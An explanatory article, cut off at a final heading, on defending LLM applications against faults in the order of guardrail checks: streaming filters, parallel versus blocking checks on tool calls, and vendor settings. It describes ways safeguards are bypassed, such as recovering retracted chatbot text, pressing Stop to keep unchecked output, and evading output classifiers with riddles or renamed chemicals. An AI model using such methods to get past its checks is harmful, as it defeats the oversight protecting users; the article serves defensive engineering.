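# Defences against attacks that exploit the order of checks in LLM applications

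## What goes wrong when checks run in the wrong order?

An LLM application is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Examples include chatbots, office assistants and customer-service agents. Ordinary code around the model collects the user's request, fetches documents, runs the tools the model calls and displays the answer. The application's pipeline is the ordered series of steps between the request and everything the application shows or does in response. Models sometimes produce harmful text or call tools in ways that nobody wanted, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail, or check, is a component that inspects a request, an answer or an action and decides whether to allow, block or alter it. This decision is called the verdict.

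A guardrail that correctly classifies everything it inspects can still fail if its result arrives after the harm is done, if the application then does something other than what the guardrail inspected, or if some path through the code skips the guardrail. An attacker who exploits the order of checks does not need to fool any of them, so making the checks more accurate does not prevent the attack.

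### One request through the pipeline

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service assistant with two tools, one that reads orders and one that issues refunds. Under the shop's rules, customers may see only their own orders, no refund may exceed the price paid, and a member of staff must approve any refund above €100. A customer, Ana, writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her €60 back.

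Ana's message first goes to an input check, perhaps a small model that looks for abuse or attempts to override the assistant's instructions. If the check allows the message, the application retrieves text that the model will need, here the returns policy and the notes on Ana's account. Anyone who can write to those documents can plant text that the model follows as if it were an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The input check doesn't cover the retrieved text, because it runs before retrieval and examines only Ana's message.

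The model then receives the shop's standing instructions, Ana's message and the retrieved text together, and generates its reply a few characters at a time. It requests the refund by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the refund tool, order 4417 and €60. Ordinary code called the dispatch layer reads the call and runs the tool, because the model cannot open an order or move money itself. A careful shop adds another check that compares the call with its rules before the tool runs. The tool's result goes back to the model, which may call another tool or write its answer to Ana. An output check inspects that answer before her browser displays it.

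Some of the things the application does along this path cannot be fully undone. These are its effects. The €60 transfer is one, and so is showing the sentence on Ana's screen, because deleting it from the page does not delete it from her memory or her computer. Reading data is a borderline case. The shop can discard an order record it fetched by mistake, but once the record is part of the model's input, it can influence everything the model writes afterwards, so it is safer to count a read as an effect too.

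Every check in the pipeline above is a blocking check, which must return its result before the next step starts. A parallel check instead runs at the same time as the step it is meant to guard. Developers have a reason to prefer parallel checks, since each blocking check adds a delay that the customer will notice.

### Three ordering faults

**An action takes effect before its check finishes.** Suppose the shop runs its fraud check in parallel with the refund tool to save a second. If the tool finishes first, the money has already been sent when the fraud check correctly returns "block".

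The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists this fault as *CWE-696*, "Incorrect Behavior Order", which covers any product that performs related behaviours in the wrong sequence. One of its examples is a function that reads a file into memory and only then checks whether the user owns it. The user never sees the file, and MITRE objects mainly to the wasted work. The same order would be worse in an LLM application, because the file might already be in the model's context. Another example comes from chip design, where a protected register accepts a new value before the permission signal has updated, and swapping two assignments fixes the fault. CWE-696 is a broad class, and MITRE advises users of the catalogue to look for a closer fit among its narrower members. The early refund fits one of these, CWE-1280, "Access Control Check Implemented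 After Asset is Accessed".

**The checked data changes before it is used.** Ana has the assistant open in two browser tabs and asks for her refund in both. In each conversation, the check looks up order 4417, finds €60 paid and nothing yet refunded, and allows the refund call. Each result is correct at the time of the check, but the shop ends up refunding €120 on a €60 order.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking something and using it, during which it can change. The resulting fault is known in computer security as TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367* defines it as a change in a resource's state, between the check and the use, that invalidates the result of the check. The best-known cases involve file shortcuts that an attacker redirects between the check and the use. MITRE adds that other cases are rarely reported publicly but are likely in code that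 tries to be secure, which makes sense, since a program without checks has no gap to exploit.

Sometimes the pipeline itself alters the data after checking it. Say the model writes a refund amount as "1.500". The check parses the point as a decimal point and allows a refund of €1.50. A later step converts the amount for the payment system but parses the point as a thousands separator, so the shop pays €1,500. MITRE's *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize", describes this mistake. Canonicalisation means converting data to the one standard form in which the application will use it, and MITRE recommends converting first and checking afterwards. The catalogue places CWE-180 two levels below CWE-696, so it too counts as a mistake of sequence.

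**A code path to the action skips the check.** The shop extends its assistant to answer emails. The new email code calls the refund tool directly, but the refund check is part of the chat page, so refunds requested by email are not checked.

This case matches MITRE's *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", which covers products that fail to protect every path by which a user can reach something restricted. CWE-180 does not describe it, because that entry presupposes a validation that runs too early, and here none runs. CWE-424's parent entry, *CWE-638*, gives an example very close to the email code. A web developer puts an access check in each page that visitors are supposed to open but leaves it out of a library file that those pages share, so a visitor who requests the library file directly gets past the check. Forged tool calls, where untrusted text reaches the dispatch layer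 looking like a genuine request, can open a similar route.

### Flowbreaking

Ordering faults in LLM applications got their own name in late November 2024, when Evron published *LLM Flowbreaking*, a post for Knostic, the security start-up where he is chief executive. He described two observations of commercial chatbots and proposed that they belonged to a new class of attack.

Evron called one of these attacks "Second Thoughts". Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT would start to answer a question on a sensitive topic, then delete the first few lines and show a milder answer or an error message instead. This is known as retraction. Knostic's researchers easily recovered the deleted text with the browser's developer tools, which record what the server sends. Evron's explanation is that the application streams the answer as the model generates it, while a monitoring check runs in parallel and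 sometimes reaches its verdict only after the user has received the text. He thinks the developers accepted this for speed.

The other observation, "Stop and Roll", concerned OpenAI's o1-mini. The application retracted an answer if the user let it run, but if the user pressed the Stop button while the answer was still arriving, the part already on the screen stayed there. Evron inferred that the button cancelled the output check along with the generation. If he is right, an application that fails closed, meaning it blocks the answer whenever a check crashes, times out or stops early, would at least have removed the partial answer.

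The screenshots and videos establish that the products displayed text and then withdrew it. Evron's account of how the products work internally is inference, which he presents as his team's "best guess". He gives no success rates, and he names o1-mini in one place and 4o-mini in another for what appears to be the same ChatGPT test. He describes one prompt as consistently reproducible, but says that such prompts generally stopped working within hours or weeks. His most serious claim is that the method drew self-harm instructions from a widely used chatbot, but he withheld the example because of its content and to give the provider notice.

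The products also date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a retest, so very little is known about how their successors behave. In June 2026 a business user of Copilot complained on Microsoft's support forum that finished answers vanished, leaving an error message (Connell, 2026, *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error*). But he also reported that restarting his computer got him one more answer each time, which sounds more like a malfunction than a guardrail. Researchers do not regard the timing problem as solved. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence while the model is still writing, because a check on the whole answer has to wait until the answer is finished.

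Evron also speculated about four openings for an attacker. Forbidden information may be so short, or come so early, that it reaches the user before the check has enough text to judge. The check may flag the text correctly but too late to stop the stream. A component may fail under load or contain an exploitable bug. Finally, under "order of operations", components may run out of sequence or not at all. The first two openings are also ordering faults, so that last heading covers only part of the subject. None of the four clearly covers data that changes after it is checked but before it is used, an omission that matters much more for a chatbot that pays refunds than for one that only talks.

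Evron advised companies to let the model finish its answer before showing any of it, and to restrict users and agents to the data they need to know. The second measure is also Knostic's product. Evron discloses that Knostic builds access controls for LLMs, and SiliconANGLE's *Knostic research unveils timing-based vulnerabilities in AI large language models* described need-to-know controls as the company's business, with $3.3 million of investment behind it. The measure may still be sound, since an assistant cannot reveal data it never had, but the two observations do little to support it because none of the published examples for either one depended on data that the user had no right to see. The first measure follows directly from what Evron saw, and Knostic does not sell it.

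### Is it a new kind of vulnerability?

Evron wanted Flowbreaking to be treated as a third class of attack beside prompt injection and jailbreaking, the practice of talking a model out of its built-in safety rules. Simon Willison, the software developer whom Evron credits with introducing the idea of prompt injection, was not persuaded. In *LLM Flowbreaking*, Willison (2024) recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 deleted a nearly complete podcast transcript in front of him because the hosts had started talking about bomb threats. He thought it was already well understood that anyone who displays text to users should expect them to be able to keep it, by copy and paste or screen capture. He calls relying on taking text back "safety theatre".

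The label matters because developers would have to wait for research if Flowbreaking were new, whereas if it is a familiar fault in an unfamiliar place, remedies already exist and the failure lies in not applying them. MITRE's catalogue supports Willison's view that the fault is familiar, since the entries for CWE-367 and CWE-180 date from 2006 and the one for CWE-696 from 2008, long before chatbots had guardrails. Schneier (2024), in *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs*, also uses an old term, "race condition", which means an error in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

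Willison made his argument about text on a screen. It also applies fairly well to tools, since a shop that pays first and hopes to recover the money is relying on the same kind of retraction. It applies less well to "Stop and Roll", where the application did not even try to take the text back. Evron has a stronger case when he complains that testing only the model and its prompts misses these faults, and one can accept that complaint without accepting that the faults form a new class. Schneier, a security technologist, agreed that the code around the model was the interesting part, and expected many more vulnerabilities to turn up there.

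### The principles of 1975

The remedies are even older than the catalogue. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) traces the list to Saltzer's experience with Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders took security seriously. Three of the eight principles underlie most defences against ordering faults.

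Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. For the shop, this means the refund tool never runs without the refund check, whether the request comes by chat, by email or from a part of the system added later. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) calls for a check at each attempt, not just the first, and proposes a design in which a new agent starts with no personal information and must request each item from a gatekeeper that consults the current policy. MITRE advises programmers to find all the code paths that might reach a sensitive resource, send them through a single checking interface, and avoid storing old decisions for reuse.

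Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly granted. Smith illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which lets nobody in from the street and lets people out only in an emergency. In a pipeline, the principle means treating a missing verdict as "block". The drawback is that Ana has to wait for her money if the fraud check crashes.

Least privilege gives each component only the data and tools that its present task needs. This limits the damage when checks run in the wrong order, although it does not correct the order. For example, an assistant answering a question about delivery dates does not need the refund tool, and if it cannot call that tool, a missed check cannot lead to a wrongful refund. Evron's need-to-know rule applies the same principle to data.

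Smith calls complete mediation "sensible but obsolete" because no single machine on a modern network makes the whole decision. An email passes through a packet filter, then virus and spam checks, and perhaps a signature check by the recipient, and each covers only its own part. He was writing about networks in 2012, but the checks in an LLM pipeline are divided in much the same way. The input check covers the question, the output check covers the answer, and the check on tool calls may cover neither.

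The description is accurate, but the principle requires only a single place where nothing happens until the necessary verdicts are in, not a single all-knowing judge. Any number of components can supply those verdicts. For actions, that place already exists, since tool calls go through the dispatch layer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every credible defence at the level of actions as a reference monitor at the tool boundary. A reference monitor, an older idea that the paper credits to Anderson, is a component that validates every access, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. The shop's email code fails the first requirement, however good the refund check may be.

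### The property to secure

All the defences against ordering faults try to secure one property: before each effect, the application must hold a valid verdict on exactly that effect. It helps to spell this out. For every effect *e* that occurs at a time *t*, there must be a verdict *v* that meets four conditions:

- *v* allows the effect;
- the check issued *v* before *t*;
- *v* concerns *e* itself, with the same tool, the same arguments and the same user, or for an answer the same words;
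- *v* is still valid at *t*, so that nobody has revoked it, no other effect has used it up, and the facts on which it rested still hold.

The shop's parallel fraud check breaks the second condition because its verdict came after the payment. The €1,500 refund breaks the third, as the check had allowed €1.50. Ana's two tabs break the fourth because the order had less than €60 left to refund by the time the second payment ran. The email code produces an effect without any verdict.

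*Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising the tool calls of LLM agents, shows how software can enforce part of this. Its monitor checks each call against the state of the task, confirms that an approval exists, and uses up that approval before the tool runs, so one approval cannot serve for two refunds. It does not check whether the reviewer was right to give the approval.

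## How can an answer be held back until its check has finished?

Most chat applications show an answer while the model is still writing it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the server forwards them to the user's browser as they arrive. Developers call this streaming, and users like it because they can start reading almost at once. But streaming splits one answer into hundreds of small outputs, and the check on each one has to finish before it leaves the server.

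### Three ways to combine a check with a stream

Suppose Ana asks which card will receive her refund. The model's input includes her account record, and the model writes out the full card number instead of just the last four digits. Anyone who has got into her account would see the number, which Ana may already know. The shop's output check recognises card numbers reliably, and the shop can connect it to the stream in three ways.

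The simplest method is to buffer the whole answer on the server. The server collects tokens until the model stops writing, runs the check on the complete text, and sends it to the user only if the verdict is "allow". The check can then use the full answer as context, but the user sees no text until both the model and the check have finished.

The server can also buffer the answer in chunks of a few sentences. It sends each chunk only if it passes the check, and collects the next chunk in the meantime. The user can start reading sooner than if the server held back the whole answer, but the check has to run on an unfinished answer.

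In the remaining design, the server sends each token immediately and runs the check in parallel. If the verdict is "block", the server stops the stream and signals the browser to remove the text it has already displayed. Ana doesn't wait, but she has probably read the card number by then.

### Why retraction cannot protect information

After the server has sent a piece of text, it controls only its own copy. A later request to delete the text works only if the program at the other end carries it out. An attacker doesn't need the browser tools that Evron's team used, because a short program can fetch the answer and ignore any deletion request. Many legitimate recipients are programs too. If the shop's assistant also reads its answers aloud over the telephone, the caller has heard the first digits before the deletion request arrives.

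A verdict that arrives after part of the answer has been shown can still limit the harm by stopping the rest. How much it helps depends on how the harm is spread over the text. A long set of dangerous instructions loses most of its value if the stream stops after the first paragraph, but a card number, a password or a patient's diagnosis is complete within a few words, so stopping afterwards doesn't prevent the disclosure.

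### How much text gets out

A developer can estimate how much unchecked text reaches the user from two numbers:

exposed characters = generation speed × verdict delay

As an illustration, a model that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces about 200 characters a second. Microsoft says guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay at each point where they run. At 100 milliseconds, about 20 characters reach the user before the check finishes, enough for a sixteen-digit card number with its three spaces (19 characters).

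That calculation assumes that the check starts on each character as soon as the model produces it. Many checks wait until they have a batch of text to judge. A digit at the start of a batch has to wait for the rest of the batch and then for the verdict. For a batch of *B* characters, a generation speed *v* and a checking time *d*, the worst case is therefore

exposed characters = *v* × (*B*/*v* + *d*) = *B* + *v* × *d*

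With batches of 800 characters, up to 820 characters can reach the user before the check finishes. Making the check twice as fast would lower that only to 810, so a developer who wants less exposure would do better to shrink the batch first.

Buffering reduces the exposure to zero but makes the user wait. The table below applies the same figures to a 1,200-character answer that takes the model six seconds to write, assuming that each check takes 0.1 seconds and that the model keeps writing during checks.

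| Arrangement | First words appear after | Answer complete after | Unchecked characters sent, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole answer | 6.1 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
| Buffer in chunks of 800 characters | 4.1 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
| Buffer in chunks of 100 characters | 0.6 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
| Send at once, check every 800 characters | almost at once | 6.0 s | 820 |
| Send at once, check every 100 characters | almost at once | 6.0 s | 120 |

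Buffering delays the start of the answer considerably but barely delays the end. With chunks of 100 characters, Ana waits 0.6 seconds for the first words, and the rest then arrives much faster than she can read it. If she reads 25 characters a second, the whole answer takes her 48 seconds. On these assumptions, there is little reason to send unchecked text. There is more reason when the check is slow or needs a lot of text before it can judge anything, for instance because it compares the answer with a source document.

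### A card number in two halves

Small chunks have their own weakness, because the check can miss text that is split between two of them. Suppose one chunk ends with the first half of the card number, "4111 1111", and the next begins with the second half, "1111 1111". The check looks for sixteen digits, finds only eight in each chunk, and allows both. Ana's browser then joins the halves, so the full number gets through even though each chunk was checked before it was sent.

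To catch a card number split across two chunks, the server can give the check the end of the previous chunk together with the new one. It also has to release slightly less text than it has checked, because otherwise the first eight digits are already on the screen when the check finds all sixteen. If the longest pattern the check looks for has *m* characters, the server holds back the last *m* − 1 characters of the checked text until the next chunk has passed. A card number with spaces has 19 characters, so the server holds back 18. Any card number that the check has not yet received in full must begin within those 18 characters or after them, so none of its digits have been sent. When the model finishes, the server checks the remaining text and sends it.

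This works for card numbers because they have a maximum length, but a harmful meaning can span any amount of text. A list of customers' names is harmless until the next sentence says that those customers are behind on their payments. SentGuard cuts the answer at the end of each sentence, which avoids splitting sentences, but its check can't account for the next sentence. An application that must prevent such disclosures has to buffer the whole answer until it has been checked, or keep the names away from the model.

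### What three products do

Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, buffers answers in chunks by default. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service collects each chunk, runs its filters on it, and then either sends it or returns an error in its place.

Customers can switch to Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token immediately and checks the text in parallel. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and warns that users may see harmful passages in the meantime. At the illustrative speed of 200 characters a second, 1,000 characters is five seconds of text, enough for about fifty card numbers.

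In an example recorded in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model begins to answer. A filter for copyrighted text finds a match, and the service stops the stream. Its message marks characters 65 to 1056 as affected, but the service had already sent all of them. The marking is coarse, so the copyrighted lines may be shorter than those 991 characters, but the marked range spans nearly the whole window. Microsoft adds that its Customer Copyright Commitment, which promises customers legal protection, may not cover text that it flags only after sending.

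Access to the asynchronous mode has widened. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, described it as limited to "approved, trusted customers", who had to apply because some harmful text might get through. Microsoft's newer page, *Content streaming*, lists it as generally available to all customers, with the same window of about 1,000 characters. The page recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools, where the application can remove text from the screen afterwards. Retracting text in this way does not protect confidential information.

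Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that in the default synchronous mode, the guardrail buffers one or more chunks and scans them before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately, and the guardrail blocks only the chunks that come after it has found a problem. AWS says the synchronous mode has "better accuracy" because every chunk is scanned before it is sent, so the advantage it describes comes from the order of scanning and sending.

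The asynchronous mode on Bedrock also cannot mask sensitive information. Masking replaces a card number, for example, with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer through, which is impossible once the text has been sent. A shop that relies on masking would lose it by switching to asynchronous mode for speed.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding checks to LLM applications, leaves more to the developer. NVIDIA's *Streaming Configuration* explains that basic streaming needs no setup, but developers who use output checks must enable streaming for those checks before the library processes the answer in chunks. Its example sets a chunk size of 200 tokens and a context size of 50, the number of earlier tokens that the check receives again with each new chunk. An overlap of 50 tokens is ample to recognise a card number split across two chunks. Neither setting determines whether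 the user receives a chunk before or after its check, so developers must confirm that order separately. At four characters a token, a 200-token chunk is the 800-character batch in the table. A server that buffers such chunks therefore makes the user wait about four seconds for the first words, while one that sends text before checking it exposes about 820 characters.

Developers feel pressure to choose speed. The page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* in the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building LLM applications, passes on users' advice to switch Azure's filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". In the thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who made that switch reported "lightning speed". These are anecdotes, but they show developers treating a safety setting as a performance bug. AI SDK also suggests a transformation that smooths the flow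 of arriving text, which would address the complaint about text arriving in big, jerky chunks without sending anything unchecked.

### The gate belongs on the server

Even with the right mode selected, the provider's filter covers only one stage of the text's path. The provider sends the text to the shop's server, which sends it to Ana's browser, the database that stores the conversation, and perhaps an emailed transcript. A single component on the shop's server, called a gate, should decide when text may go to any of these destinations. The model writes into a private buffer that no other part of the application can read, and the gate releases text only when it has an "allow" verdict on exactly that text.

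The server has to hold the answer back, because any text the browser is supposed to hide has already reached the user's machine. The browser should only explain what happened. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a block arrives as an error message inside the stream, and a comment in the sample program marks where the developer should add code to detect it. A developer who forgets would print the error as part of the answer, which is confusing but harmless if the server has withheld the blocked text. If the server had sent the text and relied on the program to hide it, the same mistake would reveal it to the user.

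Application developers can build a gate even on top of Azure's asynchronous mode. Along with the text, Azure sends a "check offset", the position up to which its filters have finished. The shop's server can receive the tokens as they arrive and forward only those before that position. In the "Hey Jude" example, the offset was 65 when the stream stopped, so such a server would have forwarded none of the flagged range. The developer also needs a rule for the end of the answer. In Microsoft's example of a harmless answer, the last offset is 506 although the checked range extends to 571, so a server that waited for the offset to reach 571 would never send the final words.

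A narrower kind of gate is enough when the position of the sensitive text is known in advance. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for the Drupal website software, passes text through until it reaches a start marker, replaces everything up to the stop marker with a safe message, and then resumes. Its documentation gives a model's written reasoning as an example of what to hide. The filter needs no classifier and causes almost no delay. But it detects only the markers, so it won't hide the same information if the model writes it outside them.

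Interruptions are harder to handle correctly than ordinary answers. When Ana presses Stop, she wants the model to stop writing, and this should not affect the check. The gate should end the generation, then either discard the text that has no verdict yet or wait for the verdict. Ana loses at most the chunk in progress. This would prevent the fault that Evron suspected behind "Stop and Roll".

A lost connection can cause the same fault without anyone pressing anything. Web servers often cancel all work on a request when the user disconnects. If the application saves the answer as the model writes it and disconnecting cancels the check, Ana will find an unchecked answer in her conversation when she returns. The check must therefore run independently of the connection, and the gate must fail closed. When her browser reconnects, the server should replay only what the gate had released.

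Another reason the gate must control the saved conversation is that an application usually sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. A blocked passage that remains in the history can therefore influence later answers even if Ana never saw it. The history should contain the released text and a note that the application cut the answer short. If the shop wants to keep blocked text for an investigation, it should store that text where neither the chat page nor the model can read it.

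A provider may return an answer unchecked when its filters fail. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if Azure's filters are down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the response carries an error message saying so. The example there is a request without streaming, so even an application that buffers the whole answer can show unchecked text. The shop's gate has to look for this error and block the answer when it finds it.

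The application also has to distinguish a block from a broken connection, because the two call for different responses. The company Gloo warns developers in its guide to streaming failures not to misclassify a stop by the content filter. The options it lists for interrupted answers include keeping the partial text, retrying a limited number of times and asking the model to continue. Retrying makes sense after a network fault, but after a block, each retry is another chance for a harmful answer to get past the check. If a check misses 3% of harmful answers, and its misses are independent, an application that automatically makes three attempts will let one through about 9% of the time (1 − 0.97³).

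### Checks that can judge unfinished text

Chunked buffering works only as well as the check can judge an incomplete answer, and ordinary classifiers do this poorly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to judge complete answers, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When they applied the same approach to each answer as it grew, token by token, the false alarm rate rose to 36.8%. They attribute the increase to training the classifier on finished text but using it on unfinished text. Repetition probably contributes too, because the classifier may judge one answer hundreds of times, and each judgement could be a false alarm.

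Their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from word-level labels in FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 questions and answers that the researchers assembled. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled every noun, verb and similar content word in those sentences as harmful. During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the whole answer, with a penalty if the monitor labels an answer harmful but none of its tokens. Only the token scorer is used after training. It counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a threshold *k*, which the researchers set at 4 after trying values up to 10.

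The largest version wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. Its macro F1 score, an average that balances false alarms and misses over both classes, was 97.5 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for the full-text classifier of the same size. As *k* rises, precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) climbs from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor catches falls from 99% to 91%.

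On average the monitor needed the first 18% of an answer to recognise it as harmful, and it caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so if a server sends text before checking it, a user would have read roughly 75 words by the time the monitor intervened. Li and colleagues designed the monitor to run in parallel with the stream and accept that some harmful words will get out. A shop could put the same monitor behind a gate, but the gate would have to hold back a good deal of text to benefit from verdicts that arrive this far into an answer.

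The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. More than a third of the harmless answers in FineHarm respond to harmful questions, which makes them harder to judge than answers to everyday questions. But if the rate did stay at 2.3% for a shop's customers, the monitor would interrupt one good answer in 44. The test answers come from the same dataset as the training answers, and nobody in the experiment tried to fool the monitor.

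Anthropic has tested its streaming classifiers against people trying to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the output as it streams. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%, which limited its practical use. Attackers could also get past it by having the model write in riddles or substitute harmless names for chemicals, because the output classifier did not receive the question needed to understand the answer.

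The 2026 system replaces the pair with "exchange classifiers", which assess the answer together with the question, in batches, while the model is writing. To reduce computation, it works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded model already computes internally for each token. Its developers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate language model. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

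A probe for unfinished text is hard to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with several paragraphs that also appear in a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest, so the probe isn't penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. They also average the score over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token doesn't stop an answer.

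That averaging suits the system's purpose, which is to stop detailed instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such instructions run to many paragraphs, so a lag of a few words makes little difference. The lag would matter for a card number, because all the digits may have been sent before the average has moved much. A shop would do better to match the pattern of a card number and hold back a short stretch of output while it checks.

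In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the original system, but its table also includes a closer comparison, a later version of the old two-classifier design that refused 0.073%. Two intermediate versions of the new design refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The bigger gain is in computation, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as the later two-classifier version. That figure doesn't measure delay, so a developer who wants to apply the exposure formula still has to measure how long each verdict takes.

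Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious weakness and no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. The rate of serious weaknesses was about a quarter of the older design's, but it is based on a single discovery and could easily have been zero or twice as high.

In the paper's separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. A flag on the last sentence counts as much as a flag on the first, which the researchers acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed. If the server streams the answer, the attacker keeps whatever was sent before the flag. With whole-answer buffering, the timing of the flag doesn't matter, because the user receives nothing until the classifier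 has finished.

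## How can a check finish before the system acts?

Holding an answer on the server protects a chatbot's users because the answer is usually the only thing the chatbot produces. An agent is an LLM application in which the model calls tools over several rounds before it answers, so it has often changed something by the time an output check runs. In the shop, the refund tool runs before the model writes "I have refunded €60 to your card". An output check that blocks this sentence hides the refund from Ana but doesn't reverse it.

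In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) lists accidental deletion, exposed credentials and stolen data among the irreversible harms that a single tool call can cause. Yang also criticises existing benchmarks for measuring behaviour only after execution. Each tool call therefore needs its own verdict before the dispatch layer runs it. The added delay depends on where the application waits.

### The refund on a timeline

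Suppose a thief has logged in to Ana's account and asks for the €60 refund. The shop's fraud check examines recent logins and returns "block" after 500 milliseconds. The model takes 350 milliseconds to write the refund call, and the payment takes another 100. (The figures are illustrative.)

If the check runs in parallel with the whole agent, the model finishes the call at 350 milliseconds and the money leaves at 450, so the check's correct verdict at 500 comes too late. Blocking the agent until the check finishes stops the thief, but the real Ana would then wait 950 milliseconds for her refund.

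The shop can also run the check in parallel with the model and delay only the tool call. The model writes the call while the check runs, and the dispatch layer holds the call until the verdict arrives.

| Arrangement | Model finishes the call | Refund sent if the verdict is "allow" | Result if the verdict is "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in parallel with model and tool | 350 ms | 450 ms | Money left at 450 ms |
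| Check before the model starts | 850 ms | 950 ms | No refund, model never runs |
| Check in parallel with model, tool waits | 350 ms | 600 ms | No refund, model's work wasted |

Suppose the check takes time *c*, the model *g* and the payment *p*. The system sends an honest customer's refund after *g* + *p* if nothing waits for the check, *c* + *g* + *p* if the model waits for it, and max(*c*, *g*) + *p* if only the tool waits. Making only the tool wait adds no delay when the check is faster than the model.

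The formula also shows why developers can easily miss the fault in the fully parallel arrangement. If the fraud check takes 300 milliseconds on a quiet test server, its verdict arrives before the model has written the call, and every test passes. Refunds start going out before the verdict arrives when the check slows down under load or the shop switches to a faster model.

Making only the tool wait for the check has two drawbacks. The shop pays for the model's work on requests that it then blocks. The check must also finish before the first effect of any kind, including the lookup that puts an order record into the model's input, so an agent that starts by reading five records saves only the time the model takes to write the first lookup.

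A shop can also shorten the wait by running several checks in parallel and letting the tool run only after all of them finish. Checks of 500, 300 and 200 milliseconds then take 500 milliseconds instead of 1,000. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for checks that don't depend on each other, but warns of race conditions if a check alters the input. If one check masks card numbers while another is reading the same message, the second may inspect either the original or the masked version.

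### The Agents SDK case

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, originally ran input checks in parallel with the agent. The GitHub user rach (2025) proposed changing this in the spring of that year. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal, saying that the behaviour was intended and that a developer could run the check in ordinary code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer answered "for latency", because an agent that starts immediately has already made progress by the time the check passes.

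A user of version 0.1.0 reported a more serious problem. The input check correctly tripped and raised its error, but the trace showed that tools still ran afterwards. In a program that runs several tasks at once, an error in one doesn't automatically stop the others, so a "block" verdict has to cancel the agent as well as report the error. But cancelling the agent can't undo a payment request that has already left the server.

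In October 2025 a code change added a blocking mode but kept parallel checks as the default. An automated reviewer warned that an early version still let the first turn run when the application streamed its output, so it would have fixed only non-streamed runs. RVV-karma, who documented the new setting that November, gave lower cost and the prevention of race conditions as reasons to use it.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the kit's JavaScript version, parallel mode is still the default, and the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time a check trips. In blocking mode, the check finishes before the kit calls the model, so a check that trips prevents both token use and tool calls. The documentation makes no exception for streaming, which suggests that the released version closed the gap the reviewer found. A shop that depends on this can test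 it with a dummy tool that only records that it ran.

OpenAI's sample programs for input checks turn on blocking mode, so developers who copy them get the safer order. But they also copy a smaller weakness from the sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. In that sample, a small model decides whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework, and the check blocks the request only if the answer is "true", so a missing answer lets the request through. That hardly matters for homework, but a fraud check built the same way would fail open.

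OpenAI's separate Guardrails library has a similar default, which the *Quickstart* documents. If a check fails to run, the library reports that it didn't trip, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires the opposite. Developers who want an error instead must turn on "Fail-Secure Mode". The stage names can also mislead, because checks in the "preflight" stage finish before the model call, but those in the "input" stage run alongside it.

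### Put the check next to the effect

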